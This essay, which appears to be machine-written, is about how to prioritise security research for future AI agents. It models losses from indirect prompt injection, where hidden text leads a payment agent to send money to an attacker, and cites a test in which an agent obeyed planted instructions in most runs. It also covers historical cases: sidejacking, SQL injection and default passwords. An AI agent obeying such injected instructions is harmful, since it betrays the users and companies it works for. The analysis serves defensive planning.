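# Prioritizing security research for AI deployments that do not exist yet

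## Why the same AI flaw can be harmless today and serious later

AI security researchers study how people can attack AI systems and how developers can stop them. Much of their work concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to answer or continue the text they receive. A language model that only writes can do limited damage, because a person still has to read the text and act on it. Companies now connect the same models to email accounts, code and payment systems, and let them work for longer without supervision. A flaw found in a model today may therefore do most of its harm in products that nobody has built yet. The foundations, companies and governments that pay for this research have to decide how much to spend on such flaws before those products exist.

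### One flaw in two deployments

Suppose a model sometimes follows instructions hidden in a document it reads. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. Prompt injection is called indirect when the attacker places the text in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Greshake and colleagues described this form in 2023.

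In the first deployment, an office worker gives the model ten documents a day to summarize and reads the summaries. An instruction hidden in a document might make the model leave out a paragraph or praise a product, but the result is usually just a poor summary.

In the second deployment, the same model runs an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. The agent reads a company's incoming mail, answers it and pays the invoices. Its tool access (the functions outside the model that it can call) includes email and payments, and it has a high degree of autonomy, meaning it does most of its work without a person approving each step. The hidden text can now cause the agent to send money to the attacker.

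A simple formula gives the size of the difference:

expected loss = documents read × share that are hostile × attack success rate × harm per success

The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Summarizer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read per day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share that are hostile | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 2% |
| Harm per success | $1 | $500 |
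| Expected loss per day | $0.00002 | $1 |

The flaw is the same in both systems, but the agent loses 50,000 times as much as the summarizer because it encounters hostile documents 100 times as often and each successful attack does 500 times as much harm. Each agent loses only $1 a day on average, but a million of them would lose $1 million a day, compared with $20 for a million summarizers. Each agent's losses are also large but rare. It encounters a hostile document every ten days and falls for one about every 500 days, so a company could run it for more than a year, see nothing go wrong, and conclude that it is safe.

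### What tool access and autonomy change

Tool access mainly raises the harm each successful attack can do. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists the impact of a standalone language model as "textual impact only", while an agent may control computing power, data, money and other programs. Tools can also raise the number of documents the AI reads, since a search or email function brings in material that no user chose.

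Autonomy also increases the number of documents the agent reads, because no person has to keep up with it. It increases the harm from each successful attack, because nobody has a chance to stop the payment. If a clerk reviewed each payment and caught nine out of ten fraudulent ones, the agent's expected loss would fall from $1 to 10 cents a day.

Tool access and autonomy often increase together, and the five-level scale of autonomy that Su and colleagues use combines them. At the third level, agents both coordinate external tools and run their own cycle of planning and acting. The two are still worth distinguishing, because an agent that can reach a bank account but needs approval for every transfer has a lot of tool access and little autonomy, while a program that summarizes thousands of web pages overnight is highly autonomous with few tools.

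The share of documents that are hostile probably also depends on the deployment. Many more attackers would plant instructions for a program that pays invoices than for one that writes summaries, and a tenfold rise in the share would increase the agent's loss to $10 a day. Counting hostile documents while most systems are summarizers will therefore tend to understate the later problem.

The remaining term is the attack success rate, the one that research on the model itself can lower. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools, including a command line and a function for sending web requests. Without protective measures, the agent followed instructions planted in a software project's files in 90% of runs. The test included the attack by design, and Goel counted any action outside the task as unsafe, whether or not it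 would have cost anyone money. The result shows that the attack can work reliably against an unprotected agent, but it does not give the rate for products with defences, which could be well above or below the 2% in the table.

Goel describes an agent by its model, its tools, the environment it runs in, and its privileges. The tendency to follow hidden instructions belongs to the model, but what an attacker can gain from it depends on the other three. A product team can therefore make a minor flaw serious by adding one tool, without changing the model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, describe this change as a move from "thinking wrong" to "acting wrong". They apply it to ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, since a false statement in a chat becomes a wrong operation once the system can act on it.

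A flaw's deployment-dependent severity is the harm it would do in a specified deployment. Computer security practitioners usually give each flaw a single score instead.

### How security teams score severity

The most common scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 are high, and scores from 9.0 are critical. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports incident response teams, publishes the rules, currently in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). The vendor or an outside analyst sets the base metrics, which describe how hard the flaw is to exploit and what damage follows in the flawed system and in other systems it can reach. The organisation that uses the software can then set environmental metrics to fit the score to its own setup. For example, a company that runs the flawed program with reduced privileges can lower the impact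 values. Threat metrics reflect whether attackers already have a working method.

FIRST wants the base score to hold for all users, so analysts must assume a deployment. They score the reasonable worst case across the environments where people run the software. If an attack needs a particular configuration, they assume the system has it. Any environmental metric that nobody sets counts at its worst value.

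Users are supposed to correct for this, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that they do, but many do not. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known flaws, publishes only base scores, and its staff assign a 10.0 when a vendor gives no details. Its *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Christopher Turner, a senior adviser to the database programme, says in *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management*, an article on the security news site README, that organisations tend to rely on the base metrics alone, which he calls incorrect.

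A flaw in a language model is harder to score because the same model may be used in thousands of products. An analyst will enter a low impact if they are thinking of the summarizer and a high one if they are thinking of the payment agent. A product that does not exist yet has no users to fill in the environmental metrics. Assuming the worst deployment imaginable would give nearly every flaw a score close to 10, so the scores would no longer help anyone choose between them. CVSS also leaves out monetary losses and the number of customers affected, so its scores cannot replace the expected loss in the table above.

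Microsoft's severity ratings for prompt injection depend on what the flaw lets an attacker do in a given deployment. Under the scheme it announced in August 2023, in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the flaw is rated critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the victim clicking anything. If the victim has to click at least once, the rating drops to important. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats the flaw as a "content-related issue" and assesses it outside the security scale. The same flaw would therefore fall outside the scale in a summarizer that only produces text, but be critical in an agent that can make payments without a click from the user.

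Other AI flaws follow a similar pattern. Data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from, is rated critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users and low if only the attacker sees the results. Rating flaws this way is clearly better than giving each a single worst-case score, but Microsoft uses the ratings to sort reports about its current software and services. If a researcher shows that hidden text can steer a summarizer, the finding counts as a content-related issue, even if the vendor plans to give the same assistant an email account the following year.

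OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, has gone furthest in scoring agents. Version 0.8 of its system came out in March 2026, as Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, reported. It starts from the CVSS base score and adds an uplift for the features of the agent:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

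final score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. Autonomy gets 0 if a person is always in the loop and 1 if the agent acts alone in live or critical systems. Tools get 0 if they are absent or read-only and 1 if they carry broad authority, for example over databases or cloud accounts. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw against real targets, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. Strong mitigations can cut the final score by up to a third.

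In an OWASP example, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an assistant with no tools. The flaw's base score is 2.1, which is low. The factors describing its surroundings add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which brings the final score to 7.1, a high rating.

The formula is less sensitive to tools than this suggests. If that assistant had unrestricted tools and full autonomy but the same base score, its final score would rise only from 7.1 to 8.2, which is still in the same band. In the illustrative example, a comparable change multiplied the expected loss by 50,000. OWASP gives a score of 9.9 to another case of malicious instructions, in which the agent has access to code tools. But the base score there was already 9.4, because the assessors took the agent's ability to run code into account when they set it. The deployment is therefore counted twice, and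 most of the difference between the two cases comes from the base score, which is supposed to describe only the flaw.

The threat multiplier matters more for early research. If no one has demonstrated the attack on the toolless assistant, its score falls from 7.1 to 4.7, which is medium. This is reasonable for a team deciding what to repair this week, but a funder who used the same scores to plan several years ahead would mark down flaws because attackers have not reached them yet. OWASP tells organisations to repeat the assessment whenever they add tools or agents. This catches the change in severity when it happens, which may be too late for a defence that takes years to develop.

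OWASP also gives advice that counts against early research on models. When the uplift is larger than the base score, it recommends prioritizing limits on the agent's autonomy and tools over repairing the underlying flaw. If developers reliably did this, funders could leave many model flaws alone. But Goel rates human approval as both the strongest protection for sensitive operations and the one that reduces autonomy the most, and notes that people who approve too many requests stop paying attention. Companies buy agents largely to avoid that work, so planning on the limits staying in place would be risky.

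### Two errors a funder can make

An early warning is a public or private report that describes a flaw before attackers widely exploit it, or before the deployment that makes it serious is common. A funder who receives one can make two opposite mistakes.

One possible mistake is to pay for protection against a threat that never comes. Companies may keep a person in charge of payments instead of an AI agent, or attackers may find that ordinary fraud pays better than writing hostile documents. In either case the predicted losses never happen, and the money is wasted, along with years of work by specialists who could have dealt with flaws that attackers were already using. The mistake is hard to confirm even in hindsight, because there are no attacks whether research prevented the threat or the threat was never real.

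The other mistake is to start the research after the design is fixed. Early on, a developer can require approval for payments with almost no extra work. This would be a secure default, a protective setting that is on unless someone turns it off. Once thousands of customers have built their accounting around unattended payments, the same change breaks their systems. Lock-in occurs when so many people use a design that changing it has become slow or expensive.

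The cost of starting late depends on the lead time, the time between an early warning and the first serious harm. Suppose the lead time is four years and a defence takes five years to develop and install. If work starts at the warning, the defence is ready one year after the serious harm begins. Waiting for that harm before starting would delay the defence by four more years, during which a million agents each losing $1 a day would lose about $1.5 billion. At the time of the warning, when the same model runs only in a million summarizers, the flaw costs their users a total of about $7,300 a year.

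## The early web: unencrypted logins and database injection

From the late 1990s people moved their mail, payments and private messages onto websites, which made two flaws in those sites more serious. One let a stranger on the same wireless network take over a user's account. Gmail, Twitter and Facebook all turned on a defence by default within six years of a well-known demonstration of this attack in 2007. The other flaw, SQL injection, let a visitor send commands to a site's database. A hacker magazine described the flaw and a sound remedy in 1998, but attackers still exploit it.

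### How a copied cookie opens an account

When someone logs in to a website, the site sends back a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and attaches to every later request. The cookie identifies the user, who then does not have to type a password for each page. In the 2000s, most large sites used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's HTTP protocol, for the login and then went back to plain HTTP. This protected the password, but the browser still sent the cookie unencrypted with every page request.

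On an open wireless network, any laptop in range can record that traffic. As Esguerra explained in a joint article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, an attacker only has to find the cookie and load it into another browser. The site then treats the attacker as the user. CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes notes on software flaws, warned that the attacker may be able to do anything the real user can on the site.

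### Demonstrations that changed little

The problem was known before it drew wide attention. Butler's *Firesheep, a day later* traces papers and tools on it back to at least 2004. In August 2007, Robert Graham of Errata Security presented Ferret and Hamster, two programs that automated the theft, which Graham called sidejacking.

Some journalists advised Gmail users to switch to the HTTPS version of the site. On 5 August, Perry (2007) pointed out in *Active Gmail "Sidejacking"* that this was not enough, because the browser would still send Gmail's login cookie over any unencrypted connection to the same address. A commenter on the Errata Security (2007) blog, apparently Perry, wrote that Google staff already knew of the flaw but gave no date for a fix. The commenter assumed that Google lacked the capacity to encrypt everything.

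Perry released another tool in 2008, and in 2009 Azim Poonawala released one aimed at Facebook. Butler and his collaborator Ian Gallagher later wrote that very little changed after each release, and that mostly technical people used the tools. Google added a setting in 2008 that kept Gmail on HTTPS for the whole session, but users had to find it and turn it on.

In iTnews' *Fighting fire with fire*, a researcher who had written to the owners of vulnerable sites said that only Google, Microsoft, Twitter and LinkedIn had replied. LinkedIn did not accept that the flaw was its own, saying the attack was on the user, not the web application.

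### The letter to Google and Gmail's change

Thirty-eight researchers in computer science, security and privacy law sent an open letter to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, on 16 June 2009. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, organised the letter. Zimmer (2009), one of the signatories, reported in *Dear Google* that they wanted HTTPS on by default in Gmail, Docs and Calendar, with a way for informed users to turn it off. If Google refused, they wanted it to at least add an HTTPS checkbox to the login page and move the existing HTTPS option up from the bottom of Gmail's settings.

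The signatories expected Google to object that encryption would slow its products. They answered that Google already required HTTPS for its health records and telephone services, and for the advertising products that earned most of its money. EFF supported the request with research on shared calendar software that found about 80% of users had kept the default access settings, whether strict or very permissive.

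Google replied the same day. Whitten (2009) wrote in *HTTPS security for web applications* that the extra cost of HTTPS "isn't holding us back". The company wanted to know whether HTTPS slowed mail in particular regions or on particular networks, and planned to try it on small samples of users. It intended to turn HTTPS on more broadly unless the trial went badly.

Gmail made HTTPS the default seven months later, on 12 January 2010. In *Default https access for Gmail*, Schillace (2010) attributed the change to the research on speed and security. Google had just announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems, reportedly to reach the mail of human rights activists. In *Google Gmail Switches HTTPS to Always On by Default*, Prince (2010) linked the change to the attempts on the activists' accounts and to the experts' appeal. Cluley, in *Gmail*, asked whether the timing could be a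 coincidence.

The attack may have determined the date, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Google had committed to the trial in June, and HTTPS only protects messages between the browser and Google's servers, so it would not have stopped an intruder already inside. The letter's contribution is harder to judge, because Whitten wrote that Google was already considering the change. At a minimum, the signatories obtained a public promise that outsiders could hold the company to. Users could still turn HTTPS off until March 2014, when Gmail removed the option (Lidzborski, 2014).

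### Firesheep

Butler and Gallagher presented Firesheep on 24 October 2010 at the ToorCon conference in San Diego (Prince 2010, *Firefox Firesheep Extension Exposes Dangers of Lack of Encryption*). The Firefox add-on listed the accounts it had captured on the local network and opened one when the user double-clicked it. The attack was the same as Graham's three years earlier, but it no longer took any skill. People downloaded Firesheep more than 129,000 times in little over a day.

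Much of the advice that followed was poor. Many people recommended avoiding open wireless networks, but Butler and Gallagher noted that a network password only adds one step for an attacker, and that an encrypted tunnel to another server moves the exposure to that server. Logging out often didn't protect users either, because Twitter, Amazon, Hotmail and others deleted the cookie from the browser but left the session valid on their servers. Only the site's owner could fix the problem, by encrypting every page and marking the cookie so that browsers would never send it unencrypted.

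Several site owners acted quickly. Butler and Gallagher reported in *Firesheep, three weeks later* that GitHub, Dropbox, Slicehost and Pivotal Tracker had taken steps to protect their users. Microsoft had announced HTTPS for Hotmail, 14 years after the service began, though each of its more than 300 million users would have to turn it on. The tool's release seems to have been the main reason these companies acted, since the flaw had been public for years and they moved within days or weeks. Facebook had not yet made a change.

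### Facebook and Twitter

Facebook then faced a real attack in Tunisia. Its security chief, Joe Sullivan, first noticed a problem on Christmas Day 2010, when users said that someone had logged in to their accounts and deleted them, according to a report that the OpenNet Initiative reproduced. Tunisian internet providers appeared to be intercepting traffic and collecting passwords nationwide. Facebook responded by sending all requests from Tunisia to an HTTPS server (Threatpost, 2011). The attackers wanted passwords rather than cookies, but they relied on the same lack of encryption.

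On 26 January 2011 Facebook offered HTTPS to everyone as an option. *Building More Secure Applications for Users* (Rice, 2011) recommended it for public access points and wireless networks, where Firesheep worked. eWeek's *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security* connected the feature to Tunisia. Firesheep and the events in Tunisia came within ten weeks of each other, so it is not possible to say which mattered more.

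Facebook took another two and a half years to make HTTPS the default. It began switching users over in November 2012, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook switches on secure browsing for all users*, and finished in July 2013. By then about 35% of users had turned on HTTPS themselves, and the rest were unprotected until Facebook switched them.

Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013), by the engineer Scott Renfro, explains the delay. Browsers block unencrypted content inside an encrypted page, so every outside developer with an application on Facebook had to obtain a certificate and upgrade, and Facebook gave them 150 days. Some older phones and mobile networks also could not handle HTTPS properly.

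Distance was another obstacle. A new HTTPS connection needs two extra round trips between the browser and the server before any content arrives. For a user in Vancouver, where a round trip took 20 milliseconds, this added an unnoticeable 40 milliseconds. In Jakarta, where a round trip took 300 milliseconds, it could add 600. Facebook avoided most of the delay by installing equipment closer to its users and reusing earlier connections. Dark Reading's *Facebook Adopts Secure Web Pages By Default* noted that Google had reported almost no effect on Gmail's performance in July 2010. That result did not carry over to Facebook, which had a billion users and thousands of outside applications.

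Twitter added an option to always use HTTPS in March 2011, and a spokeswoman told users that it was particularly important on unsecured Wi-Fi (Los Angeles Times, *Twitter adds ‘always use HTTPS’ option for encrypted tweet surfing*, 2011). Twitter made HTTPS the default on 13 February 2012, again mentioning public Wi-Fi (eWeek, *Twitter Enables HTTPS for All Users*, 2012). The timing and the stated reason both suggest that Firesheep prompted the changes, although Twitter did not name it.

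| | Setting to always use HTTPS | HTTPS on by default | Time from August 2007 to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 2008 | January 2010 | 2 years 5 months |
| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 | 4 years 6 months |
| Facebook | January 2011 | July 2013 | 5 years 11 months |

### Encryption on the rest of the web

These changes covered a small number of very large sites. In 2015, after all three had switched, only about 30% to 45% of the pages that people loaded in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Some major services still encrypted only some of their pages, and *HTTP Cookie Hijacking in the Wild* (2016) showed that these services exposed personal information to anyone who copied their unencrypted cookies.

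To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. Buying and renewing certificates was a minor expense for Google but a nuisance for someone running a small site. In 2015, Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates through an automatic process that has since become an internet standard (APNIC, *Ten years of Let's Encrypt*, 2026). Let's Encrypt now serves more than 700 million websites (Aas, *A Note from our Executive Director*, 2025).

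Chrome also eventually labelled every unencrypted page "Not Secure", which gave site owners a reason to use the free certificates. The HTTPS share in Chrome levelled off at 95% to 99% by about 2020. Let's Encrypt reports lower figures from Firefox, where the share rose from under 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years, and to close to 95% in the United States.

The certificates and the labels spread in the same years, so these totals cannot show how much each contributed. Aas, who runs the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, claims a leading role but not sole credit.

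Much of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which certificates are hard to obtain. Excluding those addresses, Thompson and colleagues put the HTTPS share at nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. Even so, a single unencrypted page load can let an attacker send the user to a hostile site.

The "Not Secure" label does not prevent this. It appears after the connection has exposed the user's data, and many people overlook it, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. In October 2026 they announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission before it opens an unencrypted connection. Google could hardly have done this in 2015, when more than half of all page loads were unencrypted. In a trial before the change, the median user saw fewer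 than one such warning a week.

### How SQL injection works

Most websites keep their information in a database and retrieve it with commands written in a language called SQL. A staff directory might look up a phone number with this command, in which the visitor has supplied the 5:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE id = 5`

If the program simply pastes in whatever the visitor types, someone can enter `5 OR 1=1` instead. The database then receives:

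`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE id = 5 OR 1=1`

Because 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns everyone's number. The visitor entered part of a command where a piece of data was supposed to go. Prompt injection has a similar cause.

The remedy is a parameterized query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder, `WHERE id = ?`, and the program passes the visitor's text to the database separately. The database treats that text only as a value, so it looks for an employee whose number is "5 OR 1=1" and either finds nobody or reports an error.

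### The Phrack article and Microsoft's reply

The first public description of database injection appeared on 25 December 1998 in *Phrack*, an online magazine for hackers. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) explained that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 would run two commands sent in the same request. An attacker could therefore add a second command to the one the web page had prepared. The attacker did not need the database password, because the page had already logged in.

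One of Microsoft's two page formats, IDC, doubled any quotation marks in the visitor's text, which stopped the attack in text fields. Doubling did not protect number fields, because numbers need no quotation marks. The newer format, ASP, had no such protection. Microsoft had included a vulnerable IDC file with an earlier version of its web server.

A colleague of rain.forest.puppy had reported this to Microsoft before publication. According to the author, whose account is the only one, Microsoft answered that it was not a problem and that nobody needed to do anything to stop it. That view had some merit, because running several commands at once was an intended feature of the database, and the mistake was in web pages that pasted in unchecked text. But Microsoft also supplied the tools people used to write those pages, and could have made the safe method the easiest to use.

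The article ended with advice that still holds. Programmers should check that numeric input is a number and double the quotation marks in text. Best of all, they should store the commands on the database server and pass the visitor's input to them as parameters. So the remedy needed no further research, unlike the defence in the earlier example, which took five years to develop and install.

The harm the flaw could do depended on what the database could reach. In May 1999, Astley and Rain Forest Puppy showed in *NT ODBC Remote Compromise* that another Microsoft database engine would execute program code hidden in a text value. Microsoft's web server ran such requests with full system privileges, so the same kind of carelessly written page that might have leaked a phone list could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

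Few programmers seem to have heard the warning. In 2001, Litchfield's *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* called the flaw "all too common" and blamed poor understanding or complete ignorance of it.

### The attacks of the 2000s

Serious harm followed within six years of the article. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, an attacker used SQL injection in September 2004 to get into the network of CardSystems Solutions, a US card payment processor, and stole card data. In 2009 US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez and others with using the same method to steal more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems and other companies.

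In 2008 attackers automated database injection. Their programs searched for ASP pages connected to Microsoft's SQL Server, the combination described in *Phrack* nearly ten years earlier, and added a second command to the one each page sent to the database. The added command inserted a link to a hostile script wherever it found text in the database, so the site passed malicious software to its visitors. The attacks altered hundreds of thousands of pages. Microsoft stated in a security advisory that the attacks exploited no flaw in its products, only websites whose programmers had not followed safe practice. rain.forest.puppy had reported a similar answer from Microsoft in 1998, but this time the company also offered tools to find and block the flaw.

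Parameterized queries spread slowly. PHP, the language of many small websites, gained built-in support for using them with the popular MySQL database only in 2004. By then, many tutorials and finished sites already used older functions that encouraged programmers to paste text into commands, and no single company could undo this lock-in. The older functions stayed in PHP until the end of 2015.

### How common the flaw is now

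SQL injection is still among the most frequent serious flaws. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the main catalogue of known flaws, ranked it second in its 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. But injection of all kinds has fallen in OWASP's ranking of web application risks, from first in 2010, 2013 and 2017 to third in 2021 and fifth in 2025.

The rankings use different evidence. MITRE counts published flaws, many of them in small applications and add-ons, and weights them by severity. OWASP relies mainly on tests of working applications. Together, the rankings suggest that the flaw has become less prominent in professionally tested software, while programmers elsewhere still introduce it. A fall in rank can also mean that other problems have grown.

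Established vendors still make the mistake too. In May 2023, the criminal group Cl0p used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-exchange program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations, although the remedy for SQL injection had been public for over 24 years.

### Why one fix spread and the other did not

Facebook's 2013 decision to turn on HTTPS by default protected about a billion people, including the nearly two-thirds who had never turned it on themselves. No company could prevent SQL injection for everyone with one decision. Every programmer had to use parameters each time they wrote a database command, since one careless command can expose a whole database. New programmers had to learn the rule as well.

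Missing encryption was also easier to detect than injection flaws. Anyone could check whether a site used HTTPS, and Chrome could check every page automatically, at first labeling unencrypted sites and later stopping before it connected to them. A browser cannot detect how a server builds its database commands. The nearest equivalent to Chrome's check is a programming framework that passes user input to the database as parameters unless the programmer deliberately avoids them. Such frameworks are now common, but they do not protect code written without them or the older programs that companies still run.

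In 1999, funding safer database functions for PHP, before millions of sites depended on the old ones, would probably have prevented much more harm than funding more research into SQL injection, which would have achieved little.

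## Connected devices: default passwords, cars and heart implants

SQL injection persisted partly because every programmer had to avoid it separately. Default passwords on connected devices (everyday equipment with a computer and a network connection) should have been easier to fix, because a manufacturer can change the password on every unit it makes. Many manufacturers did nothing until after 2016, when attackers used hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers to disrupt major websites. Researchers also warned early about cars and heart implants. Carmakers fixed the flaws that researchers showed them, though General Motors took nearly five years. There is no public record of an attacker harming a patient through an implant, which could mean that precautions worked or that the danger was always small.

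### Counting devices with factory passwords

A router or camera usually has a settings page or text console where its owner can log in and change how it works. Many manufacturers gave every unit of a model the same username and password, such as "admin" and "admin", and printed them in the manual. If the device accepts logins from the internet and the owner hasn't changed the password, anyone who has read the manual can take control of it.

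Cui and Stolfo, in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices* (2010), counted how many devices still accepted their factory passwords. Their program searched 3.2 billion internet addresses for machines that offered a web page or Telnet, an old unencrypted system for typing commands to a distant computer. It identified each machine's model by comparing its opening message with a list of known messages, then tried the published factory password for that model and recorded whether the login worked.

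The program tested 3.9 million devices and got into 540,435 of them, or about 14%. This was a minimum, because it recognised only 73 types of device and never guessed at passwords. The rates differed greatly between the main types:

| Type of device | Devices tested | Share open | Open devices (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business network equipment | 1,689,245 | 2% | 34,000 |
| Equipment supplied by internet providers | 1,362,347 | 27% | 368,000 |
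| Home networking | 445,147 | 8% | 34,000 |
| Printers and other office appliances | 132,991 | 41% | 55,000 |
| Video conferencing | 43,349 | 55% | 24,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 5,080 | 40% | 2,000 |

The scan found only about 2,000 open cameras, a tiny part of the problem in 2010. Ranking these flaws by the number of open devices would have put cameras near the bottom. But two in five of the cameras tested were open, so the number would grow quickly if manufacturers sold many more with the same passwords.

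Three types of device made up more than half of the open devices. Cui and Stolfo pointed out that an attacker could control at least 300,000 devices through three similar Telnet interfaces, and discussed how an attacker could use them for a massive denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send traffic to one target until it stops responding. They also expected new malicious software to infect far more devices than earlier programs had.

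In April 2010, researchers rechecked 102,896 devices they had found open the previous December. They could still reach 54,429, and nearly 97% of those (52,661) still accepted the factory password. Some of the unreachable devices had probably changed address or gone offline, but some owners may have blocked outside access, so more than 3% of owners may have acted. Even so, at least half of the original devices were still open after four months.

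The warning mostly failed to reach the companies that could act on it. Internet providers' networks contained 68% of the open devices, and two networks in Asia had more than 300,000. Cui and Stolfo passed their findings to affected organisations through Team Cymru, a security group with contacts among network operators. Their scanner also directed anyone who noticed it to a page explaining the project. Thirty-six network operators wrote to them, but none was an internet provider and none was in Asia.

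Cui and Stolfo's later scan, described in *Reflections on the Engineering and Operation*, found 1.1 million open devices among 5.7 million, or 20%. They had kept adding device models to the scanner, so the higher figure does not prove that the problem was growing. The remedy did not require new research, since at least one video conferencing unit, the Polycom VSX 3000, already used its serial number as its password. That would have defeated a scanner that tried the same password on every unit.

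### Botnets before 2016

A botnet is a group of infected machines that an attacker controls together. According to Cui and Stolfo, the first botnet made of home routers was psyb0t, reported in 2008 by DroneBL, a service that tracks abusive internet addresses. It infected routers mainly through default passwords. Its operators shut it down soon after the report, and some observers suspected that they had only been testing the technique. Attackers were therefore already exploiting default passwords when Cui and Stolfo published, but they had not yet done serious damage.

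An anonymous researcher took the idea further in 2012. *Internet Census 2012* describes how the researcher, at first as a joke, tried the username and password "root" on random addresses and found an enormous number of open devices. The researcher then installed a small program on about 420,000 of them and used this botnet, called Carna, to map the internet. The 420,000 were about a quarter of the unprotected devices Carna found, and many of the others were too limited to run the program.

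Carna removed itself when a device restarted, and the researcher avoided industrial equipment, but it still intruded on other people's property. In SecurityWeek's *Security Researcher Built Sketchy 420k Node Botnet to Conduct “Internet Census”*, Mark Schloesser of the security company Rapid7 said the method was unethical and illegal in most countries, although the results could raise awareness.

The researcher also found Aidra, a malicious program with tools for denial-of-service attacks, on some of the devices. It seemed to have infected more than 50,000 devices within about a day. After this, nobody who followed the subject could reasonably call a large botnet of household devices speculative, because one person had built one and publicly outlined the method, and criminals were competing for the same devices.

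### Mirai

Mirai's creators wrote it to make money. The three Americans ran or worked with a company that sold protection to servers for the video game Minecraft, and they used the botnet to attack servers and then offer to stop the attacks, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reconstructed how Mirai spread. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for devices that answered on Telnet. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62. If a pair worked, it sent the address and password to a server, and another program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began searching too.

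Mirai began infecting devices on 1 August 2016, and the number infected at first doubled about every 75 minutes. It reached 11,000 devices in ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in 20 hours. During September the botnet had between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, close to the number that Cui and Stolfo had thought an attacker could control through three interfaces. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be reinfected because its password had not changed.

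On 21 September 2016, Mirai flooded the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who reports on cybercrime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, about 35 times the average attack on the site over the previous four years. Mirai also attacked OVH, a French hosting company. On 21 October it hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues suspected that the attacker was targeting PlayStation's gaming network, which used Dyn, and disrupted the other sites by accident. About 71% of the addresses in a sample from the Dyn attack matched devices they had seen spreading Mirai, so other machines may have taken part.

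By then Mirai's creators had released its source code, and other people were running their own versions. One version used a software flaw in home routers instead of a password, and the number of infected devices rose briefly to about 600,000 at the end of November. Default passwords alone therefore don't account for the peak, but the original version still infected hundreds of thousands of devices without exploiting any programming error.

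Most of the infected devices that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Cameras, a minor category in 2010, were now a major one. Mirai's password list included factory passwords for many devices, including Dahua cameras, Panasonic printers and ZTE routers. Six years after Cui and Stolfo's count, many manufacturers were still not giving each new device its own password.

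Manufacturers had little reason to spend money on safer passwords, because the harm fell mostly on other people. On the day of the Krebs attack, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had about 41% of the infected devices, while half of Mirai's targets over the following months were in the United States. Censys notes that owners often cannot tell that a router is infected unless their connection suffers. A customer comparing two cameras in a shop would not have known which one had the safer password, so manufacturers could not expect a safer password to increase sales.

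### Laws against default passwords

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), which requires manufacturers to give connected devices "reasonable" security. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this requirement if each unit has its own password, or if the user must create a new one before using it. The law took effect on 1 January 2020, a little over three years after Mirai. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce it, so a customer with an insecure camera cannot sue under it. Under a 2020 law, the US federal government set security standards for the devices it buys, but its labelling programme for consumer products is optional.

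The United Kingdom introduced a voluntary code of practice in 2018, and binding rules took effect on 29 April 2024. The rules prohibit passwords that are shared between units or easy to guess, and require manufacturers to publish a contact for security reports and the minimum time they will provide updates. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

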